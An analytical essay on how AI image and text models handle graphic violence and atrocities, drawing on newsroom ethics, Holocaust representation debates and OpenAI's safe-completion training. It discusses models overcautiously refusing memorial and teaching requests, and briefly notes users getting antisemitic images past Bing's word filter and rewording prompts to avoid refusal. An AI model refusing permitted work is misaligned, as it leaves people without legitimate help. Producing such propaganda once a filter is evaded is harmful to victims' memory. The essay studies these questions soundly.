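The crudest filter is a list of forbidden words. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) describes tests of Microsoft's free Bing Image Creator, which in October 2023 had just started using DALL-E 3. The tool refused prompts containing "Hitler", "Auschwitz" or "torture", apparently by matching them against a list. It also refused "Dachau" but often accepted "Sachsenhausen", another concentration camp. It consistently refused "Nazi" but often accepted "SS-Einsatzgruppen", the squads that shot hundreds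 of thousands of Jews.

The list did not stop users of the forum 4chan, who were presumably among its targets, from producing antisemitic propaganda with the same tool, including a poster for an invented Pixar film in which a smiling Hitler stood in front of starving and dying prisoners.

Such a filter affects memorial and educational requests most, because they name the event or place. Someone designing a poster for a remembrance day has to say what it commemorates, and "a candle and a list of names for Auschwitz" contains the forbidden word although the picture would contain no violence. A check on the finished image would allow it, but the word filter stops the request before the image is made. Someone who wants gore can describe bodies without naming a place, and if one word fails, he will probably try another. A teacher with a class in ten minutes is more likely to give up. The filter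 also blocks the best-known atrocities most reliably, since whoever writes the list will think of those names first.

Rewording a prompt is a poor remedy for refusal because it often changes the prompt's meaning. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless prompts to avoid refusal. Refusals fell, but only 66.2% of the rewritten prompts about sexual content and 44.0% of those about illegal activities kept their original meaning. A teacher who replaces "Auschwitz" with "a prison camp" may get her picture, but the request no longer mentions the event she is teaching.

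Bellingcat's findings cannot show how Bing Image Creator treats the word "Auschwitz" today, because Microsoft has changed the tool since the test. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported that the company began blocking more phrases, including "pro choice" and "pro life", after an employee complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. In March 2026 Microsoft started moving the tool to a model of its own, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s MAI-Image-2 enters the top three AI image generators in the world* (2026). Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.5 Model Card*, for a later version, lists violent or gory content as a common risk and describes filters on both prompts and outputs.

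OpenAI moved in the other direction. In March 2025 Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, published *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* on the blog reservoirsamples, describing a shift away from blanket refusals. She argued that a complete ban on swastikas, for example, could prevent serious discussion, so OpenAI would try to identify harmful uses instead. By September 2026 OpenAI was using a language model for the first check on a prompt. Unlike a word list, a language model can in principle tell a memorial from a celebration.

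### The case for flat refusal

*AI, Holocaust Distortion and Education* is Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden's account of an October 2024 conference. Richardson-Walden, who directs the Landecker Digital Memory Lab at the University of Sussex, writes that strict limits on image generators come as a relief because people can't simply "imagine" the Holocaust. She also worries that if generators become part of everyday life and never show the Holocaust, it may fade from public consciousness.

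The argument about false evidence is the best reason for her relief. A generated photograph of a death camp looks like a document but is invented, and it can lose its label and context once it leaves the system. Refusing to make the picture prevents this. Memorials already have to deal with such images. Gedenkstätten Hamburg's open letter *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (January 2026) described a surge of entirely fabricated content about National Socialism. After the Hermannstadt case, the Auschwitz Museum asked the makers of all AI systems for safeguards against ridicule of the victims. It pointed out that such a portrait is sometimes the last known photograph of a victim.

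This is a strong argument against photorealistic pictures of real atrocities and altered photographs of real victims. It is much weaker against a charcoal drawing and has almost no force against the novelist's invented village. It also has little to do with gore. The altered portrait showed no injury, so a rule that blocked only blood would have allowed it.

A second argument is that the world does not need more gore, since archives and news agencies already hold plenty of real pictures of violent death. The usual reply is that people who want such images will get them from a system without filters, which is true of determined users. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused only 1.5% of the harmful violence prompts in Cheng and colleagues' test, the same share as for the harmless ones. But most people use whatever tool is readily available, so a popular service that refuses can still reduce the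 number of graphic pictures in circulation. This argument supports refusing explicit pictures, but not refusing the whole subject.

Refusal also protects people who never asked to see an image, such as classmates and strangers who come across it later. Richardson-Walden mentions moderators too, who review traumatic content, often for very little pay. When a system refuses at the prompt, they have no picture to review. But a company can put graphic images behind a warning or refuse only explicit ones, and people are much less likely to see a page of prose by accident.

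Flat rules are also predictable. A system that has to guess a stranger's purpose from one sentence will refuse some teachers and help some trolls, whereas a total ban treats both the same. Jang concedes that broad restrictions always feel safest and easiest. She objects that companies notice the harm their systems do but seldom notice the good that a refusal prevents, because nobody sees the lesson or poster that was never made.

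According to Computer Weekly's *Researchers say AI fails to describe complexities of Holocaust*, the Sussex lab told the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body, that commercial image generators refused almost every request for pictures of the Holocaust. DALL-E produced only a wreath, elderly hands with a barbed wire fence, or something like a ghost in a library. Richardson-Walden said this made the Holocaust invisible, or abstract to the point of absurdity. She still thought the guardrails were better than false or distorted data, but asked developers to look for a middle ground with the help of experts. The briefing covered systems that predate OpenAI's change of policy, so ChatGPT may be less restrictive now.

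Whoever runs a generative model decides which subjects it refuses, and may have reasons other than concern for victims or viewers. When Makhortykh and Bareikytė tested the Russian generator Kandinsky, it blocked every prompt about Russian attacks on Ukrainian cities.

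## Literal depiction and the tests that newsrooms apply

A model that does not refuse a request may show the harm in full, so its developer needs a way to decide when that is justified. News editors have long made this decision, often within hours of a death. Developers can learn a lot from them, with the major caveat that editors start from a photograph somebody took, not a generated image.

### What editors ask before they publish

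The New York Times has no blanket policy on pictures of the dead. Its director of photography, Meaghan Looram, said in 2022 that editors consult one another instead, according to the Associated Press's *NY Times images of slain Ukrainian civilians show war's toll*. They ask whether the news value demands that readers see the photograph, whether it portrays people in a dignified manner or feels exploitative, and whether they would make the same decision if it came from another country.

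The Associated Press (AP), a global news agency, has two thresholds for publishing graphic pictures. John Daniszewski, its editor for standards, explained them to Poynter (2023), a journalism training institute, in the first week of the war between Israel and Hamas. Editors discuss whether a highly graphic picture's news value justifies showing it. They are less restrictive with material for other newsrooms, which can apply their own standards, and they flag it as graphic. They often hold such pictures back from material that goes straight to the public, or put a warning in front of them. A model's developer serves two similar groups, businesses that build on the model and can add their own checks, and members of the public, who cannot.

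The BBC answers to an outside regulator, Ofcom, whose code for broadcasters requires that the context justify potentially offensive material. In Ofcom's *Section two*, such material includes violence, distress and violation of human dignity. Context includes the programme's editorial content, the service that carries it and the time of broadcast. Broadcasters should also give viewers information that would help avoid or reduce offence. Ofcom's *BBC online material code*, a 2026 draft, covers written text, pictures and sound.

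Newspapers in continental Europe disagree about printing graphic images as much as newsrooms elsewhere do. In 2015 the French newspaper Libération was criticized for printing none of the photographs of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian boy who had drowned. The German tabloid Bild printed one, received many complaints, and then published an issue without any pictures to show readers what they would be missing. Nieman Reports' *How Newsrooms Handle Graphic Images of Violence* quotes the editor of Bild's website, who argued that people must force themselves to look.

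Editors ask much the same questions even when they disagree about the answers. What is the picture for? Could they tell the story without it? How does it treat the dead person and the family? How prominently will it appear, and will people get a warning first? Would they decide the same way about a victim closer to home?

The experts who spoke to The Journalist's Resource raised motive more often than any other issue, and considered web traffic and subscriptions bad reasons to publish. Barbie Zelizer offered Nieman Reports a test of necessity, which she admits is fallible: if a story cannot be told without the photograph, an editor must publish it, however distressing it is. The test is stricter than it sounds, because editors can tell most stories without any particular picture.

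In *Visual representation of armed conflict-related deaths*, Santini (2025) describes a European Court of Human Rights case about a magazine photograph of a dead French prefect. The court considered the violence of his death and the trauma it caused his family, and found that the magazine's wide circulation had made the trauma worse. Santini infers that social media should carry a heavier responsibility, since pictures there reach a vast audience and may circulate forever.

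Most editors favour warnings, but Jessica Auchter, who studies images of the dead at Laval University in Quebec, is less sure. She told The Journalist's Resource that editors who add a warning also shape the story by telling people how to respond, and that there is a case for letting a hard truth interrupt someone's morning coffee.

### Nairobi, 2019

On 15 January 2019 five armed men attacked a hotel and office complex in Nairobi and killed at least 21 people, and the Islamist group Al-Shabaab claimed responsibility. Before the siege had ended, The New York Times published an AP photograph of men slumped dead over the tables where they had been having lunch. Columbia Journalism Review reported that people were still trying to find their parents and children at the time. Nieman Reports' *“Foreign” lands are not foreign in a globalized world* (2019) notes that Bild and Britain's MailOnline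 also published the pictures, but the Times attracted the most criticism. The Media Council of Kenya gave the Times 24 hours to take the pictures down and threatened its journalists' accreditation.

Looram and Marc Lacey, the Times's national editor, answered readers' questions, and the Kenyan newspaper The Standard reprinted much of the exchange in *New York Times on why it used gory Dusit terror attack images* (2019). Looram said that editors in New York had chosen the picture. They generally try not to identify victims or show unnecessary blood, she said, but avoiding such pictures altogether would obscure the effects of violence and make debates over terrorism "bloodless". Lacey, who had lived in Kenya for five years, admitted that some colleagues now thought the Times should not have run the photograph.

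The critics objected to more than the blood in the photograph. Stephen Maingi, a software engineer in Nairobi who started a petition, went through the Times' coverage of attacks in Florida, California, Brussels and Manchester and found no photographs of bodies, according to KPBS (2019). George Ogola, a journalism scholar at the University of Central Lancashire, called the photograph sensationalism and argued that expecting dignity for victims is not censorship. Poynter noted that the website had given readers no warning, and presented the argument that a written description could have been accurate and less disturbing.

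The Times said it applied the same rules everywhere. In a statement quoted in iMediaEthics' *New York Times defends graphic photo of Nairobi terrorism attack*, its standards editor listed similar pictures from New York, London and Manchester. Some years earlier, Poynter reported that the paper had used much the same terms to defend a bloody photograph of a man shot in New York. Looram added that photographers in Western countries often have less access to crime scenes. That is a fair answer to Maingi's comparison, since nobody knows whether equivalent photographs of the other attacks existed. The timing is much harder to defend, because the photograph would have been just as newsworthy two days later, when more of the families would have known who had died.

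Editors moved the picture to a less prominent place in the article, and the Times wrote new guidelines. iMediaEthics' *NYT, AP, USA Today on Why they published Dead Migrants Photo* summarises them. Under the guidelines, editors should take enough time and consult senior colleagues if necessary. They should consider how newsworthy the event is, how crucial the photograph is to the story, and how it is likely to affect loved ones, survivors and the community. They should also ask whether they would judge the photograph the same way whoever the victims were and wherever they died.

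That June the Times had to decide whether to publish a photograph of a Salvadoran father and his 23-month-old daughter, who had drowned in the Rio Grande as they tried to reach the United States. At least a dozen editors discussed it for almost two hours, and they published it online and on the front page but not on social media. They decided to publish only once they had verified that the photograph was genuine. The case for showing the public an event depends on knowing that it happened.

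### Irpin, 2022

On 6 March 2022 Russian mortar fire killed Tetiana Perebyinis, her children Mykyta and Alisa, and Anatoly Berezhnyi, a church volunteer who was helping them flee Irpin, a town outside Kyiv. The photographer Lynsey Addario, on assignment for the Times, was close enough to be in danger. Her photograph shows Ukrainian soldiers tending to the four bloodied bodies beside the road.

The Times ran the picture across four of the five columns at the top of Monday's front page. Editors had attached a warning to the paper's tweet about the attack, but they could not warn people who saw the printed paper. Senior staff discussed the picture because it was so graphic. PetaPixel's *How Journalists Decide Which Sensitive War Photos Get Published* (2022) reports that they concluded exposing the war's brutality mattered more than decorum.

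The case for publishing was stronger than in Nairobi because Vladimir Putin was denying the facts. CBS News' *This is a war crime* recounts that he repeatedly said his forces were not targeting civilians. Fred Ritchin, a former dean of the International Center of Photography's school, told the AP that these denials made the photograph important to show, and that the Times had used it in a way that respected the victims' privacy. Daniszewski told Columbia Journalism Review that the AP had embraced the job of documenting war crimes against Ukrainian civilians.

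Jody Santos, who teaches journalism at Northeastern University, was not sure she agreed with the decision. In Northeastern Global News' *War is about suffering and death*, she explains that newsrooms generally seek consent or wait until the next of kin know, which conflicts with the pressure to publish when a picture may be evidence of a crime. Serhiy Perebyinis had been tracking his family's phones from a distance. He saw on Twitter that a family had died, then came across Addario's photograph and recognised their luggage, according to Mediaite's *Ukrainian Man Finds Out His Wife and Children are Dead* (2022). He later said it was important that somebody had recorded their deaths and that the whole world should know, as The Irish Times' *They died by a bridge in Ukraine* reported. His approval matters a great deal, but he gave it after publication, so no editor could have relied on it.

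A still picture can establish who died, where, and roughly how, but not where the mortar crew was aiming. In The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* citation, the judges credited the photograph with clearly showing that Russia was targeting civilians. Supporting that conclusion also requires Addario's account of shells landing closer and closer to a civilian escape route, and the video her colleague Andriy Dubchak took of the explosion. Even the best photographic evidence depends on words, and on a witness whom other people can question.

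### Charlie Kirk, 2025

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, in front of hundreds of people at a college in Utah. Many of them were filming. Most traditional outlets left out the moment of the shot. They showed Kirk tossing a hat to the crowd just before it and people running just after (Bauder, 2025, *Graphic video of Kirk shooting was everywhere online*). The celebrity news site TMZ and the New York Post posted video with Kirk's body blurred.

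Their caution had little practical effect. Poynter's *The haunting reach of political violence online* (2025) cites a Times count of more than 11 million views on X in the two hours between the shooting and the announcement of Kirk's death. Many people came across the close-up video by accident, with no warning.

Some people thought the outlets looked out of touch, even condescending, for withholding a clip that anyone could find. Ren LaForme, Poynter's managing editor, replied that somebody still has to decide what the public should witness, and that showing violence immediately and without context does its own harm. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Bauder that established outlets can signal through restraint that society should stigmatise such violence rather than treat it as normal.

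The video's wide availability was an argument for leaving it out of the news. The Irpin photograph contradicted a government's account, but hundreds of people had seen the Utah shooting, so no editor needed to show the wound to establish that the shooting had happened. The close-up could add only detail, which is a much weaker reason to show a man's death to his family's neighbours.

### Whose bodies editors show

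Others had complained before Kenyans did that editors treat foreign bodies differently. For *Death Makes the News* (2017), Jessica Fishman examined three decades of photojournalism in about six major American newspapers. According to Nieman Reports, she found that the larger a disaster abroad was, the more likely papers were to print graphic pictures, and that the opposite was true of disasters in the United States. After domestic disasters, papers often printed pictures of flags and rescuers. Black Americans were an exception. For example, the front page of the Times showed the body of Michael Brown, whom a police officer shot in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014.

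Looram's point about access explains part of the difference. American police usually tape off the scene before a photographer arrives, while Ukrainian officials bused photographers to Bucha to record the massacre there. But access does not explain all of it. After the assassination of the Pakistani politician Benazir Bhutto in 2007, many American outlets printed photographs of dismembered bodies around a weeping man in a brown jacket. He was at the scene for more than an hour, but iMediaEthics found that none of the Western journalists present had learned his name. Rhonda Shearer, who runs iMediaEthics, said this would never happen at an American scene.

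Some people want their dead to be shown abroad. The Ukrainian photojournalist Alexey Furman told Nieman Reports that it pained him to watch American colleagues photograph dead Ukrainian fighters. Yet in the village of Mykolaivka, an angry resident dragged him to a body in the rubble because people there wanted the world to see it. Equal treatment therefore means asking the same questions each time, including what the people in the picture and their families want, rather than showing the same amount of gore for every country.

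Another critic, David Shields, accuses the Times of showing too little of war's ugliness. For his book *War Is Beautiful*, he studied about 1,000 of the paper's front-page war pictures and found recurring motifs, such as fatherly soldiers with children and mourners posed like Mary holding the dead Christ. He concluded that a reader who saw only the Times would think that "war is heck". Shields and Fishman can both be right, since a newspaper can show foreign bodies often and still prefer the ones that resemble paintings.

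Photographers sometimes compose a picture carefully so that people will keep looking. When James Nachtwey sent his Bucha photographs to The New Yorker, he told colleagues that he had tried to make them bearable. Claudia Milne, who oversees standards at CBS News, avoids images so harsh that viewers will turn away and learn nothing. Beauty becomes a problem when it changes what the viewer thinks happened, for instance by making a slaughter look like a noble sacrifice.

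### Which reasons apply to a model

Auchter told The Journalist's Resource that the most compelling reason to publish a graphic photograph is that it belongs in the evidentiary record. That reason does not apply to generated images. A model asked for the Irpin road would produce suitcases, soldiers and bodies, but nobody could recognise their wife's luggage in the image. Times editors checked that the Rio Grande picture was genuine before debating it, but a generated image can't be checked this way because there was never a scene for it to match. A government that wanted to deny an attack could also expose one generated image as fake to cast doubt on the real photographs.

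That reason also applies to text, within limits. Text proves nothing by itself, but if a model reports that four people died on a road out of Irpin and names its sources, a reader can check the claim against the photograph, the video and the husband's account. The reason no longer applies if the model invents a wound for a real victim.

A model has less to go on than an editor when judging an image's purpose, because an editor knows her own newspaper's motives, but it can consider what the user wants the image to do. Daniszewski says that the AP avoids showing hostages in ways that would benefit their captors and allows limited use only as proof of life. A generated image cannot prove that a hostage is alive, so a realistic one would keep the propaganda value without the only justification the AP accepts.

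An image can also violate a person's dignity without being gory. Santini describes the Red Cross's reading of the Geneva Conventions, under which publishing an identifiable picture of a prisoner of war can be wrong even if the picture is not insulting and the publisher means no harm. This reading also protects dead prisoners. The law she discusses concerns photographs of real people, but the same reasoning applies when a prompt names a victim or supplies her portrait.

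Equal treatment may be the easiest newsroom principle to test in a model. A developer could send the same request many times, changing only the place, and compare how often the system refuses, how much blood appears and whether victims' faces are visible. The results would probably differ by place because image models learn from existing pictures. If newspapers have printed more pictures of African and Asian corpses than American ones, a model may well have learned to produce them more readily. The developer can also rule out an explanation available to the Times, that police kept photographers away from American crime scenes.

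Developers have little control over how prominently a generated picture is displayed or whether it carries a warning. A user can post it anywhere, and the next viewer may see it without a caption. Editors accept some graphic pictures because they control the setting, and can move a photograph down the page, as the Times did. Because developers have less of that control, they have reason to be stricter about realistic images than newspapers are.

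### The teacher's request

In request A, a history teacher asks for a photorealistic picture of prisoners at Sobibor. The table below applies the newsroom questions to that picture and to a written account of the same subject based on museum records and survivors' testimony.

| Question | Photorealistic generated picture | Written account from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Teaching, a good reason | Teaching, a good reason |
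| Necessity | Adds no knowledge of the camp | Tells pupils what happened |
| Dignity and family | Invented faces take the place of real victims | Can use victims' names and their own words |
| Prominence | Fills a classroom screen, and pupils can copy it | Pupils can copy it, but sources can stay in the text |
| Warning | Can prepare pupils for horror, but a copy may lose the label that says it is invented | The teacher can prepare pupils before they read |
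| Same standard | The system should treat a recent massacre in the teacher's own country the same way | Victims of every atrocity should get the same care and detail |

The picture fails the necessity test. It would fail even if it showed no injury, only thin men standing beside a hut, because the teacher wants it to show what Sobibor's prisoners looked like and the model lacks that information. A rule based only on purpose, such as an exception for educational use, would allow the picture because her purpose is excellent.

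The teacher can reasonably reply that most of the surviving photographs show SS staff, so a class that sees only those sees the camp as the murderers wanted to remember it. She wants the prisoners to be visible too. But a picture of an invented prisoner would not show her pupils any of the real ones. Survivors' testimony describes what prisoners went through, and portraits taken before the war, where they exist, show actual people who died there. A system can help her find these and can write the account. If she asked for an obvious illustration instead, it would be less likely to be mistaken for evidence, and the decision would depend more on dignity and on her pupils' ages.

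The answer could have been the opposite for a real photograph. An editor with a genuine picture of prisoners at Sobibor would have a very strong case for publishing it, however distressing, because so few photographs of the camp exist.

### When a text needs explicit detail

Newsrooms disagree about graphic words as well as graphic pictures. According to the Online News Association's *Sensational and Gory Material*, some journalists think readers can understand that an attacker "sexually mutilated" someone without a description, while others think sanitising a horrible event is more dangerous than showing how bad it was. Investigators face the same choice. Santini cites the Berkeley Protocol, a guide to investigating crimes with publicly available online material, which suggests leaving out the full extent of suffering, in writing as well as in pictures, when showing it is unnecessary.

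Necessity is therefore the test for a text, and it works best when applied to one detail at a time. A detail is necessary if, without it, a reader would be wrong about what happened, who did it, or whether it was a crime.

Courts in Germany, Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands have convicted people of war crimes for photographing the war dead or sharing the pictures. Santini explains that judges generally looked for signs of mockery, such as a broad smile and a victory sign, or a foot placed on the body. Some of the findings consist almost entirely of such details, so if a model wrote only that the defendant had "treated the dead disrespectfully", the reader would not know what he did or why it was a crime. If he put his foot on the body, the summary has to include that. It can probably leave out the condition of the body, unless the charge includes mutilation.

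Forensic and medical details are also evidence of how people died, and a softer phrase may spare the reader but removes that evidence. Bound wrists and a gunshot wound in the back of the head suggest an execution, whereas shrapnel wounds suggest shelling. It would be false to write that someone who was executed "died in the fighting". In a famine, a doctor's description of wasted muscles and swollen legs helps distinguish people who starved from those who died of something else.

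When a model works with testimony, the witness has already decided what matters. Jeff Bauman, who lost both legs in the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, came to think that the photographer who recorded his injuries had helped him by showing that "bombs tear flesh and smash bones". A model that summarised his words as "Bauman was hurt" would override his judgement. In Donbas, a father invited Vice News to film the funeral of his eleven-year-old daughter. The editors first blurred her face, then agreed to show it on YouTube but not on television, after their correspondent argued that the father wanted people to know his pain. A model should keep everything the witness included in a translation or full transcript, and should keep the details on which the account depends in a summary.

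A relative's wish does not always decide what should be shown. Columbia Journalism Review describes a man in a Ukrainian hospital who pulled the blanket off a wounded boy, exposing his genitals as well as his injuries, and urged the photographer Nora Savosnick to show what the Russians had done. She told him she could not take that picture. A writer can show the boy the same respect by describing the wounds that matter as evidence and leaving out the rest.

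Every detail a model includes has to come from a source, and the text should name that source. Language models can write plausible descriptions of injuries that nobody recorded, and an invented wound in a factual account is a false claim about a real person's death. If there is no record of how someone died, the text should say that nobody knows.

For the Sobibor lesson, the written account should say that SS men and their guards forced people into gas chambers and killed them with engine exhaust. Without that, pupils might think most victims died of hunger or disease, as many did in other camps. They don't need a description of the bodies to understand how the victims were killed.

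## Indirect rendering: conveying harm without showing all of it

Editors who decide against a photograph of a body usually still want a picture of what happened. Simon Balzert, a German journalist, found in his thesis that Spanish newspapers published images of the dead and wounded significantly more often than German ones. He then wrote guidelines on graphic pictures, which the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle published on a blog in 2013 as part of *Bloodshed in the news*. He suggests that instead of a dead child, an editor could show the child's clothes covered in blood, which he thinks conveys the same message and upsets people less.

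A picture of a child's bloodstained clothes conveys most of the message. It shows that the child bled, but not that the child died or who was responsible, so a caption has to add that. For this reason, Balzert tells editors not to publish a graphic picture unless they have room for text beside it. All indirect rendering has this weakness, because it depends on the viewer or a caption to supply what it leaves out.

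### What the viewer has to supply

The best-studied substitute for showing a death is showing the moment before it. In *About To Die*, Barbie Zelizer follows such pictures through two and a half centuries of American news and sorts them by how much a viewer can know. Pictures of certain death show someone who did die, like Lee Harvey Oswald wincing as the bullet hits him. Pictures of possible death leave open whether the people in them died, like the picture of a starving Sudanese child watched by a vulture. Pictures of presumed death show only the place, such as the burning towers on 11 September 2001.

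A picture that stops just before a death leaves viewers to imagine the rest. Zelizer argues that images of corpses often push people away, whereas images of someone about to die draw them in and make them feel for that person. The portraits that the Khmer Rouge took of prisoners before killing them contain no violence, and they are terrible only to someone who knows that the prisoners were killed. Zelizer's material is good evidence of which images editors choose and how the public argues about them, but weaker evidence of what viewers think and feel. The moment before the violence is also not always the gentler choice, as Meta's example of a woman threatened with a chainsaw shows.

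Depicting only the aftermath of an atrocity requires the audience to know more. Claude Lanzmann, the French director of *Shoah*, a film of more than nine hours about the murder of Europe's Jews, first visited the site of the Treblinka death camp in the winter of 1978. He recalled in *Resurrection* (2013), a lecture he gave in Paris, that he stood among the memorial stones for an hour or more and was "not particularly moved" by the cold, peaceful landscape. Then he drove around the area, saw a road sign for the hamlet of Treblinka, and felt as if lightning had struck him. He compared himself to a fully loaded bomb that had lacked only a fuse. He had been reading and interviewing for almost five years by then, and a visitor who had read nothing would have seen only a road sign.

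Exact names and numbers can convey harm to people who know less about the events. In the Jewish sections of Parisian cemeteries, Lanzmann noticed photographs on graves with captions saying that the person had died in Auschwitz or Treblinka in 1942 or 1943. Those graves contain no remains. A number can have a similar effect when it describes a process. Lanzmann said that three hours after a train brought three, four or five thousand people to an extermination camp, the Germans had gassed them all, burned the bodies and scattered the ashes. Readers can work out from those two figures how fast the camp killed people, which they can't learn from a total in the millions.

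Art Spiegelman, the American cartoonist whose book *Maus* tells how his parents survived the Holocaust, uses a family tree to convey his relatives' deaths without drawing anyone dying. The tree, compiled by his cousin Simon, shows the names in one branch of the Spiegelmans at the start of the war and empty boxes at the end. In *A Conversation with Art Spiegelman* (Spiegelman and Della Coletta, 2023), he calls it more powerful than any two panels in *Maus*.

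A witness's face and voice can convey an event that nobody could film. The most famous scene in *Shoah* shows Abraham Bomba, a barber whom the Germans forced to cut women's hair inside a gas chamber at Treblinka just before they died. Lanzmann filmed him cutting a friend's hair in a working barbershop, having rejected a women's salon as obscene. Bomba begins in a neutral, detached voice and evades the precise questions. Lanzmann sensed the tension rising and had his cameraman change the film with five minutes still left on the reel. A minute or so after the crucial question, Bomba wept and begged him to stop, but Lanzmann kept filming. Viewers get some idea of what Bomba saw by watching him become unable to go on.

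The scene depends on Bomba having been there. If a model generated a weeping survivor of Treblinka, the tears would not be evidence of anything. In fiction, anyone can use the technique, because readers know the witness is invented.

Distance can be physical, as in a view from across a valley, or it can be a matter of tone. Spiegelman thought much Holocaust art was "very high pitched" and in 1987 said he wanted something more subdued, with "distancing devices" such as animal masks, according to remarks on the University Art Museum's website. A drawn style also removes detail. Spiegelman admired the old comic strip *Little Orphan Annie* because its characters had blank eyes, so readers had to imagine the expression. He found that more moving than faces whose feelings the artist had made explicit.

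### Whether genocide may be shown at all

Lanzmann spent twelve years on *Shoah* and used no archive pictures. No footage exists of the killing in the extermination camps, and the familiar images come from concentration camps such as Bergen-Belsen, where the Allies filmed the corpses of people who had died of typhus. He left those pictures out because they would have misled viewers about how most of the victims in his film died. He also thought it truthful to show no bodies, because the Germans had destroyed them.

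Lanzmann objected to acted scenes for different reasons. In March 1994, the month Steven Spielberg's *Schindler's List* won its Oscars, he wrote in *Schindler's List is an impossible story* that there was "a ban on depiction" and that fiction about the Holocaust transgressed it. He argued that actors could not convey people who had suffered for months or years and died in fear. He also thought that images kill the imagination, and that Spielberg's gave audiences a hero to identify with and be consoled by.

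His most extreme claim was that if he had found secret footage, shot by an SS man, of 3,000 people dying in a gas chamber, he would have destroyed it. "I cannot say why," he wrote. This is by far the weakest part of his position, because he gives no argument for it and it would mean destroying real evidence of a crime. It makes a little more sense given his view that the extermination needs no proof and that asking for any is obscene.

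In 2001 a Paris exhibition tested that position with four photographs. Prisoners in a Sonderkommando, one of the squads of Jews whom the Germans forced to empty the gas chambers and burn the dead, took them at Auschwitz in August 1944 with a camera that the Polish underground had helped them smuggle in. The film left the camp in a toothpaste tube. According to *The Special Case of Four Auschwitz Photographs* (Crane, 2008), these are the only surviving pictures of any part of the gas chamber operations. The art historian Georges Didi-Huberman opened his catalogue essay about them by claiming that to know, we must imagine for ourselves.

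The replies appeared in *Les Temps modernes*, the journal Lanzmann edited. Gérard Wajcman accused Didi-Huberman of treating the photographs as holy relics, and critics feared that the four blurred images would come to stand for the entire genocide. Others worried that the images would attract people looking for a thrill, or put viewers in the position of the killers. Wajcman and Elisabeth Pagnoux also argued that the pictures showed nothing people didn't already know, as Feyertag (2008) recounts in *The Art of Vision and the Ethics of the Gaze*.

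Didi-Huberman answered that no photograph could show the whole Holocaust, so a critic who demands that will end up rejecting every photograph. In a passage of his book reprinted by the film institute Arsenal Berlin, he also calls the words "unsayable" and "unimaginable" well meant but lazy, because prisoners did speak and take pictures, at enormous risk. Treating Auschwitz as beyond description also unwittingly repeats the secrecy the Nazis wanted.

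He was strict about how people should look at the photographs. Publishers had cropped them to bring out the figures and tilted them so that people stood upright. Someone had retouched the naked women waiting to die, which made them look young and attractive. Crane explains that the cropping also removed the black border, which was the edge of the doorway or window where the photographer was hiding. Each change made the pictures clearer but removed some of what they recorded. An image model asked to "restore" them would probably make the same changes.

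Feyertag thinks that neither side understood the other's motives. The evidence favours Didi-Huberman, because the photographs exist and people took them so that others would look. But his defence depends on prisoners having taken the photographs, so it doesn't support generating a photograph of a gas chamber, which Lanzmann would have abhorred. Both sides therefore give reasons to refuse that request, but not a novelist's request for a scene in an invented village, since Lanzmann based his ban on what he saw as the unique horror of the Holocaust.

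### The mice in *Maus*

Spiegelman broke Lanzmann's rule by drawing Auschwitz, but nobody could mistake his drawings for photographs. In *Maus* the Jews are mice, the Germans cats and the Poles pigs. He told the literary scholar James Young that he needed to show the events "without showing them", a remark Young (1998) discusses in *The Holocaust as Vicarious Past*. Young points out that the animal heads are masks that draw attention to themselves. When Spiegelman's father, Vladek, passes as a Pole, the reader can see the ribbon that ties on his pig mask.

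The masks also solved a practical problem, because Spiegelman had no photographs of most of the people in his father's story and said he would "get it wrong" if he tried to draw each face. The mouse heads are almost blank, so a reader can imagine individuals in them without thinking that Spiegelman knew what they looked like. He said the blankness creates both distance and intimacy.

Art Spiegelman drew Jews as mice in *Maus*, but he was careful about facts. Few people had cameras in Auschwitz, so he studied drawings by prisoners, often ones who did not survive. His mother, Anja, had written down her memories, but his father, Vladek, burned the notebooks after her suicide. Spiegelman did not make up her account. As Young describes it, he lets readers know her story only by its absence. A language model could easily write Anja's diary, but it would be a fabrication.

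Some people object to the way *Maus* draws Jews as mice and Poles as pigs. Spiegelman readily admits that dividing people into species was Hitler's idea, and he tried to make the metaphor break down, for example by giving stripes to the child of a mixed marriage. When he needed a visa to do research in Poland, an official told him the pigs were upsetting. Indirectness didn't protect the book from censorship either. In January 2022 a Tennessee school board removed it from the eighth-grade curriculum, citing nudity and swear words.

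### Training a model to soften a request

A model learns what to leave out during training, whereas an artist decides. OpenAI's safe completion method has two stages. In the first, Yuan and colleagues gave a reasoning model the written policy on a subject and had it consult the policy before answering. They discarded the unsafe answers and trained the new model on the rest, with the policy removed from the prompt. In the second, one grader scored each answer's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward was r = h × s.

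Suppose a user asks for a massacre scene and gives no purpose. The scores here are invented. A bare refusal might get 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, a very explicit scene 0.2 and 1, and a scene that leaves out the wounds 1 and 0.7. The rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so training favours the softened scene. But if the policy allowed explicit wounds in a novel, the explicit scene would score 1 on both, and training would favour it instead. The method trains a model to soften whatever the policy penalises, without giving it a view of its own about gore.

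Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained to give safe completions or to refuse. On 2,000 real prompts about wrongdoing, human reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, with the rest ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. An automated grader also found safe completions more helpful, though its scale gave a hard refusal the lowest mark by definition. The tests covered wrongdoing, erotica, hate and private information, but not graphic violence.

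OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports tests in which thinking mode, which softens harmful requests, broke the rules in 6.7% of its pictures before any filter was applied, compared with 22.0% for the ordinary mode. The prompts covered every category OpenAI tracks, so these figures are not specific to gore.

After filtering, almost the same share of each mode's pictures would have reached a user in breach of the rules: 0.9% for the ordinary mode and 0.8% for thinking mode. The filters caught 96.1% of the ordinary mode's bad pictures but only 87.5% of thinking mode's, perhaps because the ones that remained after training were harder to spot. Softening therefore did little in this test to reduce the number of bad pictures that people would see. It mainly gave users an acceptable picture when their request would otherwise have been blocked.

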